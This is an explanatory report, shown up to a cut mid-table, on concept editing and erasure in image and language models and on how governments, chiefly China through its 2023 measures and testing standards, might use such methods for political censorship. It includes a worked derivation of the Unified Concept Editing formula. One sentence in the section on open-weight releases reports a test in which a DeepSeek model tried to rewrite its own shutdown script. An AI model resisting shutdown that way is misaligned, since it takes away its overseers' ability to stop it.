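# Concept Editing and State-Directed Political Censorship of Generative Models

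## What concept editing is and where a model can be censored

Concept editing is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it treats one named thing, such as a person, event or symbol, differently while the rest of the model works much as before. When the aim is to stop the model from producing the thing at all, the practice is usually called concept erasure. Researchers have worked on it since about 2023, mostly to remove nudity, copyrighted artistic styles and the faces of real people from image generators. A government with power over a developer could order the same operation against political content. No public record shows that one has, or that any developer has made such an edit for political reasons. However, researchers have erased politicians in experiments for other purposes, and there is a good deal of evidence that Chinese chatbots withhold or reshape political information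 by some means.

The experiment closest to a political case is in *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which erased 100 famous people from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator. Most were actors and musicians, but the list also included Barack Obama, Bill Clinton, Hillary Clinton, Ronald Reagan and Theresa May. Kim Jong Un was on a second list, of 100 people the edit was supposed to leave unchanged. The edit mapped every erased name to "a person". A face-recognition program identified the right celebrity in 96.5% of the pictures before the edit and 4.3% after it. If a user asks the edited model for Bill Clinton in an official photo, it will probably produce a photo of an unknown man, with no notice that anything is missing. In this example, Clinton is the target of the edit and "a person" is its anchor, the harmless concept the model produces instead.

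Lu and colleagues wanted to protect portrait rights and copyright and to prevent explicit images, not to enforce a ban on Clinton. They wanted the replacement pictures to look natural because a garbled picture is a worse product. But their procedure takes a list of names as its input, so it would work as well on dissidents as on film stars, provided the model could already draw the dissidents.

### Models, weights and prompts

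A generative model is a program that produces new text or images in response to a prompt, which is the user's request. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has billions of weights, and training automatically adjusts them slightly with each example until the output resembles the training material.

An image model such as Stable Diffusion first turns the prompt into a list of numbers. It then starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, using those numbers as a guide, until a picture is left. A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, writes its answer one fragment at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything before it. In both kinds of model, what has been learned about Bill Clinton, for example, is spread across many weights that also do other work, so there is no single entry for him that an engineer could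 look up and delete.

An edit must target one concept without disturbing related ones. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, explains that concept editing assumes concepts are at least partly separable inside the model. The survey defines concepts broadly, including the Eiffel Tower, the style of Van Gogh, nudity and "freedom". It adds that one of the methods it reviews, which edits the part of the model that processes the prompt, struggles with abstract targets such as "church" and "freedom". This limitation matters for censorship because a political idea is a more diffuse target than a face.

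Who holds the weights also matters. Some developers keep them on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, creating open-weight models that anyone can download, run and change. University researchers could edit Stable Diffusion 1.4 because it is an open-weight model.

### What researchers built it for

Concept editing means changing a model's weights, or its internal activity while it runs, so that it treats one named concept differently. *ACE* (2025) defines the task as modifying a finished model so that it can no longer generate a given object, person or artistic style. The motive has hardly changed in three years. Developers train image models on enormous collections scraped from the web, and *VisualErase* (2026) notes that nobody can filter such collections exhaustively, so the models can reproduce artists' styles, real people's faces and explicit content. Concept editing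 is meant to remove these abilities after training.

Unlearning is a related line of work that changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. According to Xie and colleagues, unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples, often to comply with privacy law, while erasure aims to suppress an idea wherever the model picked it up. Many papers use the words interchangeably, and "unlearning" is more common for language models.

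Censorship rarely comes up in the erasure papers. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) presents its method as a way to meet "ethical and legal standards", and the misuse it warns of is reversing the method to undress people in pictures. *CE-SDWV* (2025) names over-censorship as a risk, but by this it means the inadvertent loss of legitimate art and culture. The wider safety literature already treats some political content as risky. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for testing the safety of image models, includes mockery of a political system in its risky content, along with recognisable pictures of Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden. Erasure works the same way whether removing such content counts as safety or censorship, a dispute this report takes up later.

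### Four places to intervene

Concept editing is one of several ways to stop a model from producing content on a subject. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the standard methods for making AI models safe also make good censorship tools. They compare three points of control: the training data, the later training that shapes a model's answers, and controls that act while the model is running. They do not list editing a single concept separately, but it deserves its own category because it combines properties that they assign to different categories.

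| Where | Who can do it | Cost | How lasting | What a user notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whoever runs the original training | Very high | Deepest; the gap stays until someone supplies the material again | Usually nothing, since the model just seems ignorant |
| Post-training | Whoever holds the weights and has enough computing power | Moderate to high | Persistent, but more training or a cunning prompt can undo it | Often an open refusal, sometimes a slanted answer |
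| Edit to one concept | Whoever holds the weights | Seconds to hours on the image models tested | Travels with every copy of the edited weights, though attacks can bring concepts back | Often nothing, since the output looks normal |
| Service filter | Whoever runs the service | Negligible to moderate | Superficial; it stays behind when the weights move | Usually a block message, but nothing if the filter rewrites the prompt |

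Filtering the training data is, in principle, the most thorough option. Chinese companies remove problematic material at the start and build lists of sensitive keywords, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Ball and Hackemann cite. But a censor who thinks of a new name after training has finished must train the model again, and Lu and colleagues say retraining Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Filtering is also unreliable. Lu and colleagues ran 4,703 risky prompts through three models and counted exposed body parts in the pictures. The original model produced 743, a later version trained on cleaned data produced 586, and the edited model produced 111. This comparison explains why the field turned to editing, though it may overstate editing's advantage when the target is political, because a dissident's face is much rarer on the web than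 nudity.

Post-training is the stage after initial general training in which developers teach a model how to answer and what to refuse. They use human ratings of sample answers, written guidelines, or sets of prompts that the model must decline. A developer who picks the raters and writes the guidelines can shift the model's answers across a whole area of politics at once, which no single edit does. Post-training changes the weights, but Ball and Hackemann describe the change as shallower than a gap in the training data, because the model often still has the knowledge.

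Editing one concept takes far less computation than retraining a model. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong et al., 2024) describes a method that edits a model in three seconds by direct calculation, without further training. Lu and colleagues use eight pictures per target, generated by the model being edited, and fifty short training steps. They didn't rerun one rival method because it needed four professional graphics cards for over twelve hours, though even that is very little compared with retraining. These are image models, and small ones by current standards, so the figures don't carry over to a large chatbot. If a model's weights are public, it can also be edited without the original developer's cooperation.

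Some methods act at run time without changing the weights, which makes the boundary between concept editing and filtering less clear. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) puts all of these methods in one family. Those that alter the model's internal activity as it runs are concept editing in the sense used above. But using a second model to reword the prompt before the image model receives it is a form of filtering, because it doesn't intervene in the image model itself.

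A service filter is software around a model that blocks prompts or answers without changing the model. In 2023, the US image service Midjourney used one to block requests for images of the Chinese president. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) reports that the service accepted a request for a portrait of Joe Biden among Disney characters but rejected the identical request for Xi with the notice "The phrase 'President Xi' is banned". Some users got around the filter by rearranging their words. The Decoder reported that Baidu's image generator similarly rejected a prompt for Tiananmen Square in 2022, with a message that the content did not meet "the relevant rules". More elaborate filters inspect the picture instead of the prompt. One is *SafeVision* (2025), whose "Political" category covers politicians, protests and flags.

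Anyone who has a model's code and weights can switch off its filter, which researchers gave as a reason for inventing concept erasure. The same reasoning applies to a censor, who can use a filter to control a website but not an open-weight model on a student's laptop. An edit goes wherever the edited copy goes, but it doesn't change unedited copies already in circulation.

### What counts as state-directed political censorship

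*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) defines censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out under regulatory compulsion. Modern censorship tends to work this way. Here, political censorship means restricting information or expression about public affairs, including leaders, dissidents, protests, parties and contested history. It is state-directed if a law orders it, if a developer must censor to get a licence, or if a developer censors in advance because it expects trouble from the authorities otherwise.

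Anticipation is hard to establish. Ball and Hackemann suggest that a developer might apply the strictest country's rules to all its users to save the expense of separate versions, which they call "preemptive obedience". Midjourney's ban on "President Xi" could be an example, but it could equally be a commercial decision made without considering Beijing's reaction. The on-screen notice is consistent with both explanations.

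Some models pick up a political slant without any state ordering it. In *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, the journalist Osmonbekov (2026) describes a *Nature* study in which researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight American model, on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. State-scripted text of this sort is widespread on the Chinese-language web, so developers anywhere can include it in their training data without meaning to.

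Refusals can spread in the same accidental way. For *An Export We Don't Want*, Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about freer ones. The Board ran the tests from an address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. It calls this "censorship-by-proxy", "deliberate or not", and says in its full report (Oversight Board, 2026) that applications built on these models may be inadvertently passing on the restrictions. This is concerning, but it is not state direction as defined above unless someone can show that a developer acted on a legal demand or out of fear of one.

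### Refusal, framing and substitution

Forms of censorship also differ in what the user sees. In a refusal, the model declines to deal with the request. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate. None gave any information about him, and one suggested changing the subject. When the testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese laureates, it began the list, but the whole text vanished from the screen once it reached the letters "Liu". This looks like the work of an output filter, a crude method that still lets the user know the subject is off limits.

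State-aligned framing gives no such signal. The model answers, often at length, and either repeats the official account or leaves out what contradicts it. In a response to Reporters Without Borders, Alibaba's chatbot Qwen described the Uyghur camps in Xinjiang as centres for education and vocational training. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measures such framing in models that accept both images and text, testing each subject once with a photo and once with only a name. Two of the patterns that Pan and Xu found in wholly inaccurate answers are also forms of state-aligned framing. In one, the model disputes the question, as when a Chinese model replied that no official information showed that Wei Jingsheng is a democracy activist. In the other, the model answers evasively, for instance by describing internet regulation without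 mentioning the blocking of foreign sites.

In silent substitution, the model delivers something else as though it were the thing requested, as happened with Bill Clinton. Pan and Xu found what looks like a case of this in text, where a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as "a Japanese scientist" known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. This may be censorship, but it may also be an ordinary error, because language models invent biographies for people they have little data on. Even the non-Chinese models in the same study gave completely inaccurate answers to between 6% and 10% of the questions, compared with about 8% to 22% for the Chinese models.

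Whether a substitution goes unnoticed depends on the user. Anyone who remembers the 1990s will see that the man in the photo isn't Clinton, but a user who has never seen the banned person's face has nothing to compare the picture with. A censor would most want to reach the second kind of user.

None of these outputs shows where someone intervened. A refusal can come from post-training or a filter, and framing can come from the training data without anyone intending it. Even a swapped face doesn't prove an edit, since a service may reword the prompt before the model receives it. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how automatic rewriting can change the people in a picture without the user asking for it. The evidence therefore has to address whether concept editing could censor a model thoroughly without ruining the rest of it, and whether anyone is using it for that. Experiments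 on open-weight models can largely show what an edit can do, but a chatbot's answers aren't enough to show that a government or developer is using one. That requires inspecting the deployed model, or testimony and documents from the people who built it.

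## What governments require of generative models

China has published detailed rules on what generative AI services may tell the public, including the number of test questions and the score a model must reach. The rules are good evidence of what the Chinese state wants from developers but much weaker evidence of how developers comply, because most of the rules specify results that a company can usually achieve in several ways. Other governments' demands are either narrower or poorly documented.

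### The Interim Measures of 2023

China's basic national regulation on generative AI is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other state bodies.

Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. The list also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which many other countries restrict. The political items are much vaguer. For example, the measures don't define harm to the nation's image or name any person or event it covers, so an accurate answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre could count as harm.

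Article 4 also requires providers to make their content more accurate and reliable, but it does not specify what to do when the accurate answer is forbidden. Because Article 9 holds providers responsible as the producers of whatever their models generate, a cautious provider would presumably omit the answer.

The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so a Beijing laboratory can run an uncensored model for research without breaking these particular rules. Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it only sells access through a programming interface. Article 20 has the CAC notify other bodies to take "technical measures" against services run from abroad, presumably by blocking them.

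Article 14 applies after a model produces illegal content. The provider must promptly stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, "employ measures such as model optimization training to make corrections", and report to the authorities. Optimisation training is a form of post-training because it further trains a finished model. The words "such as" make it an example rather than a requirement, so a provider that erased the offending concept with a direct edit could fairly claim to have corrected the model. It is less clear whether a new service filter would be enough on its own.

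Services that can shape public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file with the regulator under Article 17. Under Article 19, inspectors may ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and they must keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential. If a Chinese developer had made a political edit to a model, the regulator might well know about it despite the lack of public evidence on concept editing, because its inspectors would have no duty to tell the public and some duty to keep the information confidential.

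### The standard and its question banks

The measures don't specify how to check a model against Article 4. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the first tests. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, required providers to assess their models before filing and submit the results. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on TC260-003, is numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and has been in force since 1 November 2025.

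The "T" marks a recommended standard, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence. However, the standard's introduction lists filing among the work it supports, and a company can't properly launch a public chatbot without filing. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, which take the test themselves, helped draft the standard alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

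An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. The first eight fall under "socialist core values" and closely follow Article 4. Nine more are kinds of discrimination, and the rest include copyright infringement, defamation and unreliable medical information. Only three of the 31 are clearly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. But this count can mislead. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, judged an earlier draft to be mainly about preventing output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET (2025) counts pornography, hate speech and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power as such output.

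The standard contains no list of forbidden names or events. Each provider has to compile its own keywords and questions, within these minimums:

| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each "core values" risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | None |
| General test questions | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
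| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each listed subject, including China's system, history and "heroic martyrs" | Refuses at most 5% |

Leaving the lists to companies encourages them to be overcautious. A company that isn't sure whether a name is sensitive loses little by adding it and could get into trouble by leaving it out. Providers must also update the keyword library at least once a week and the test questions at least once a month. They can easily update a filter that often, and perhaps edit a single concept, but they can't retrain a model from scratch that often.

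In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may ask for far more than the published minimums. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that it requires 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts reportedly concern political ideology and criticism of the Party.

### Testing a model against the numbers

Suppose a company about to launch a chatbot has written the smallest question banks the standard allows. Its staff draw 1,000 of the 2,000 general questions at random, put them to the model and read the answers. They find a problem in 70 of them, so the model scores 93% and passes, since the pass mark is 90%. The company then draws at least 1,000 questions again and has software check the answers, with the same pass mark.

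There is no separate pass mark for politics. The three clearly political risks need only 50 questions each, or 150 out of 2,000, so a sample of 1,000 will include about 75 of these questions. A model that gave forbidden answers to all 75 and clean answers to everything else would still pass, with a score of 92.5%.

This model would probably fail the refusal test. Staff draw 300 of the 500 questions that the model must refuse. At least 60 of the 500 cover the three political risks, so about 36 of those will be in the sample. The model may answer no more than 15 of the 300, which means it must refuse at least 95%. If it answers all 36 political questions, it refuses at most 88%.

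The company cannot pass the last test by making the chatbot refuse anything to do with China. Staff draw 300 questions from a bank of 500 that the model is supposed to answer, and it may decline at most 15. Nine of the bank's subjects concern China, including its system, beliefs, ethnicity and history. They make up at least 180 of the 500 questions, or about 108 of the 300 in the sample.

The standard requires a chatbot to refuse only questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. The chatbot therefore has to answer most questions about Chinese history and politics without saying anything that harms the nation's image. State-aligned framing meets both requirements, and audits of Chinese chatbots have found plenty of it, although the standard does not explicitly require it.

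This example assumes that the company follows the standard carefully, which it may not. The 2024 document let providers run the assessment themselves, and CSET doubts that companies racing to release new models will heed the standards fully. Each company also writes its own questions, so outsiders can't check the results against them.

### Which techniques the rules mention

None of these texts requires a particular technique, but their examples cover three of the four places where a developer can intervene. One is the training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard tells providers to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and to filter everything else before training. In a manual check of at least 4,000 filtered items, 96% must be clean. The state also intervenes directly. According to Ball and Hackemann, Chinese authorities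 blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, in 2023, and *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training.

The 2025 standard's examples of measures for the model itself are all forms of post-training, such as fine-tuning on answers that staff have labelled for safety, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. For the service around the model, the standard requires providers to detect forbidden input with keywords, classifiers or similar means, and to suspend users who repeatedly enter it. The 2024 document set the threshold for suspension at three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets providers choose the threshold. The 2024 document also called for providers to guide models towards "positive" content in every conversation, but the 2025 rules on checking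 what users type no longer mention positive content.

The standard's examples don't include concept editing, although phrases like "other methods" could include it. The standard mentions machine unlearning only as a way to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model, so that line doesn't show that China asks companies to make models forget political facts.

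The 90% pass mark applies to "model-generated content", defined as the model's direct output before any other processing. A company therefore can't rely on an output filter to reach the mark and has to change the model itself, by cleaning the training data, adjusting the model in post-training or editing it. This is the closest the published rules come to creating a demand for concept editing, and ordinary post-training may be enough to reach the mark. The standard doesn't specify whether a block message from a filter counts as a refusal by the model.

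### Would silent substitution pass?

An image generator could be edited so that a dissident's name produces a picture of an unknown man. In the general test, that picture would count as clean because it contains none of the 31 risks. If the name came up among the questions that the model must not refuse, the edited model would also do well, because it would produce a picture instead of refusing.

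It would do badly on the questions the model must refuse. A strict examiner would mark the stranger's portrait as a failure to refuse, however harmless it is. The company could train the model to refuse the prompts in that bank and use the edit for the many other prompts that mention the dissident in passing.

The rules on accuracy are a weak obstacle to false output. The standard requires "technical measures" to reduce errors, but the assessment only checks that the company's documents describe such measures, and it sets no minimum accuracy. Gross inaccuracy is among the 31 risks, but only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information. A false biography in text is a little riskier for the company than a false face in an image. An examiner who knew who Liu Xiaobo was and wanted to raise the matter could class the answer that called him a Japanese nuclear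 scientist as defamation or as "false and harmful information".

So an edited model could pass most of these tests without the user learning that anything was missing. The standard makes providers disclose the "limitations of the service", but it doesn't require them to list the subjects they have suppressed.

### Weights released for download

The rules are written for services and fit open-weight models poorly. Both the measures and the standard define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, for instance through a chat window or a programming interface. A developer that only posts its model's weights online is not clearly a provider, but another company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in mainland China is, and must meet the requirements.

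TC260 closed part of this gap in its 2024 document, which required anyone building a service on another company's foundation model to choose a model already filed with the authorities. The 2025 standard omits that clause from its model requirements but adds rules for models that run on a user's device, such as a phone. The device must carry a keyword library to check the model's output, keep safety logs, and download new keywords when it is online. This on-device filtering works only where the manufacturer controls the software.

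The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the Chinese standards committee TC260 published in September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, warns that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that nobody can update every copy at once. It also warns that attackers can tamper directly with a model's weights, and that a model may retain sensitive information it has not "forgotten". This last warning concerns leaks of personal data. Neither it nor the line about backdoors in the standard calls for political unlearning.

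The published rules don't require developers to censor weights before releasing them. But if a developer releases the same weights it trained to pass its home country's tests, any political restrictions from that training may also reach users in countries where the rules don't apply.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a DeepSeek policy of 3 December that requires separate approvals for offering a model on the company's hosted service and for releasing it as open weights. This is company policy, not law, and it concerns dangerous capabilities rather than political speech. The article also reports a Concordia AI test that shows how much a model's behavior can depend on the software around it. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

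### Enforcement in 2026

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against what it calls disorder in AI applications. The first phase targeted models whose providers had not filed them, platforms with weak safety checks and filters, poisoned training data, and missing labels on AI-generated content. The regulator's notice, reprinted as Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), reports action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products and 26,000 accounts. The authorities also removed over 6 million pieces of content and took down nine open-source datasets. Removing the datasets affects what anyone can train on, including developers who offer no service in China.

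The second phase covered what people make with AI. By early September the authorities had removed another 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors.

The published cases don't support citing these millions as a measure of political censorship. The longer Chinese notice, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), lists seven types of case, including vulgar remakes of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*, fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, disturbing cartoons for children and chatbot characters with pornographic dialogue. None is about criticism of the government. Political items may well be among the removed content, since "false information" can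 be interpreted broadly and the CAC gives no breakdown. The tests before launch may also have already dealt with most political output, or the regulator may prefer not to publicise such cases.

The notices are more useful for what they report about companies' responses. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of digital fingerprints, which recognises known banned files. Zhipu built a separate model to review conversations in which a user's intention changes over several turns. DeepSeek added a step to its data processing that looks for malicious samples, and the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their checks on training data and output. All of these measures filter either training data or the service's inputs and outputs. Neither notice mentions editing a model, though a short press notice would be unlikely to include that detail.

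The penalties for services that refused to make corrections ranged from warnings and fines to removal from app stores and closure. Framework 3.0 imposes no such penalties. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), describes it as a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee companies. In a Chinese version of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer adds that the framework sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. If regulators treat these limits as binding, open-weight models may face more restrictions than they did under the 2023 measures.

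### Demands from other governments

There is much less evidence about other authoritarian states. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the governments of Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, among others, have intervened in AI models or tried to develop their own in line with their political agendas. They mention this in a single sentence and don't discuss any particular law or test. The reports suggest that China isn't alone in wanting politically obedient models, but they don't establish what these other governments require of developers or what happens to those who don't comply.

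In the United States, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and may have to pay for taking the model out of service.

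The US order applies only to the government's own purchases, so a company can still sell a model with different politics to other customers, and can ignore the order if it doesn't want federal business. China's measures bind any provider that serves the mainland public. The US order also allows vendors to build in ideological judgements if users can readily discover them, for example in the model's standing instructions. An undisclosed edit that made a model avoid one side's arguments would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

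Its effects could still reach beyond its legal scope, because a developer that wants federal contracts might find it cheaper to sell everyone the same version. Ball and Hackemann describe growing pressure from the Trump administration on technology companies to change their models, for instance by removing instructions about diversity. If a company did this to its public chatbot for fear of official retaliation, the change would count as state-directed. Removing an instruction is much simpler than concept editing, because the instructions are plain text that the company adds to each conversation, and removing them leaves the weights unchanged.

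## How a concept is removed from an image model

Researchers remove a concept such as Bill Clinton by editing an image model's cross-attention layers, which connect the words of a prompt to the unfinished image, because the model has no separate entry for him. In 2023, removing one concept took a thousand training steps. Newer methods remove a hundred names with a few seconds of arithmetic.

### How words steer the picture

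Stable Diffusion, as Kim and Qi explain, has three parts: a text encoder for the prompt, a denoising network that produces a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder that expands it to full size. Engineers can edit the text encoder or the denoising network. An edited encoder also works in other image models that use the same encoder, but retraining an encoder takes a large, carefully made set of examples. Most of the weight-changing methods in the survey alter the denoising network instead.

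The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4). The encoder works from left to right, so a token's vector also reflects the words before it. "Clinton" after "Bill" gets a different vector from "Clinton" after "Hillary", so an edit can in principle remove one person and leave the other.

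These vectors enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies a token's vector c by two weight matrices to get the token's key, W_k c, and its value, W_v c. Each patch of the unfinished picture has a query, a vector that reflects what the patch looks like so far. The layer compares the query with every key, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it adds to the patch. Where a face is forming, for instance, a layer might take 70% of its input from "Clinton", 20% from "photo" and the rest from the other tokens. Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture a word has an effect, and the values determine what appears there.

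A word's vector is multiplied by one matrix to produce its key and by another to produce its value, so an engineer can calculate exactly how changing either matrix will alter the result for any word. The effects of changes elsewhere in the denoising network are harder to predict.

### Training a model away from a concept

The first well-known erasure method used training. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) removed a concept from Stable Diffusion using only the concept's name, without collecting any images.

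Their method reverses something the model already does. To follow a prompt closely, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in the picture twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution, and the model exaggerates it. For an erasure, a frozen copy of the original model makes both predictions for the concept's name, c, and the researchers train a second copy to predict this instead:

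ε(no prompt) − η × [ε(c) − ε(no prompt)]

Here ε is the predicted noise and η sets the strength of the erasure, normally 1. Because of the minus sign in front of η, the words "Van Gogh", for example, now push the picture away from swirling brushstrokes instead of towards them. Training takes 1,000 small updates on half-finished pictures that the model generates itself.

The effect depends on which of the model's weights are trained. When Gandikota and colleagues trained only the cross-attention layers, Van Gogh's style disappeared if the prompt named him, and other artists' styles hardly changed. When they trained the other layers, Van Gogh's style faded regardless of the prompt, even if it named another painter. They preferred the second method for removing nudity, which often appears in images when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A political censor would similarly have to choose between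 removing a leader only when the prompt names him and also removing him from other images, such as a classroom with his portrait on the wall.

With this approach, each concept needs its own training, which is a drawback for anyone with a long list to remove. The engineer also doesn't choose what appears in a concept's place, since the model is trained only to move away from the concept.

### Calculating the new weights directly

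A few months later, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaced the training with a single calculation, usually known as UCE. UCE generalises a technique for editing facts in language models. It also extends an earlier method that could turn "a pack of roses" from red to blue but tended to change other concepts too, so an edit making doctors female might also make teachers female. UCE added an explicit list of concepts to protect.

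Call the original matrix W₀ and the edited one W. Each target has a vector cᵢ and an anchor with vector aᵢ. Each concept on the protected list has a vector pⱼ. After the edit, the target should produce what the anchor used to produce, so W cᵢ should equal W₀ aᵢ. A protected concept should produce what it always did, so W pⱼ should equal W₀ pⱼ. With long lists no single matrix can satisfy every demand, so UCE looks for the one with the smallest total error:

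E(W) = Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ aᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W pⱼ − W₀ pⱼ‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first sum measures how far the targets still are from their anchors, and the second measures how far the protected concepts have moved.

E is a quadratic function of W, shaped like a bowl, so it is lowest where its slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to W, setting the result to zero and dividing by two gives:

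Σᵢ (W cᵢ − W₀ aᵢ) cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ (W pⱼ − W₀ pⱼ) pⱼᵀ = 0

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that a product such as cᵢcᵢᵀ is a square matrix. Collecting everything that contains W on the left:

W (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ) = W₀ (Σᵢ aᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket on the left isolates the new matrix:

W = W₀ (Σᵢ aᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

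The engineer only has to look up the vectors, fill in the formula and overwrite the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. For a name of several tokens, UCE edits the last one, which already carries information about the others. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors together span all 768 dimensions, so in practice programmers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the last bracket, which also discourages large changes.

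The original matrix W₀ appears only once in the solution, at the front, so every cross-attention layer gets the same correction. The edit therefore has the same effect as replacing the token's vector before it reaches those layers. The edit doesn't change the weights that draw Clinton's face, which helps explain why attackers can sometimes bring an erased person back.

### A worked example in two dimensions

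Two numbers per vector are enough to show how the formula behaves. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The target is c = (1, 0), its anchor is a = (0, 1), and there is one protected concept, p = (0.6, 0.8). Writing each matrix row by row, with a semicolon between the rows, the three products are:

- acᵀ = [0, 0; 1, 0]
- ccᵀ = [1, 0; 0, 0]
- ppᵀ = [0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

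The first bracket in the solution is acᵀ + ppᵀ = [0.36, 0.48; 1.48, 0.64]. The second is ccᵀ + ppᵀ = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64], and its inverse is [1, −0.75; −0.75, 2.125]. Multiplying the first bracket by this inverse gives the new matrix:

W = [0, 0.75; 1, 0.25]

Its columns are (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.25). Multiplying by the target (1, 0) gives the first column, so the target now produces (0, 1), which is what the anchor used to produce. The protected concept produces 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (0.75, 0.25) = (0.6, 0.8), the same as before, so both kinds of error are zero.

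The edit also changes concepts that nobody listed. For example, a politician from the same party might lie at (0.8, 0.6), between the target and the protected concept. That concept now produces (0.45, 0.95), which is closer to the anchor's original output than to the target's. The anchor's own output changes too. If the target is Clinton and the anchor is "a person", a prompt for "a person" now produces (0.75, 0.25), which is mostly Clinton.

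The obvious repair is to put the anchor on the protected list as well. But two-dimensional space has no room for three separate demands, and the formula settles on a compromise, W = [0.18, 0.24; 0.82, 0.76]:

| Concept | Vector | Output before | Output after the first edit | Output with the anchor protected too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| Protected concept | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.30, 1.10) |
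| Unlisted neighbour | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.95) | (0.29, 1.11) |
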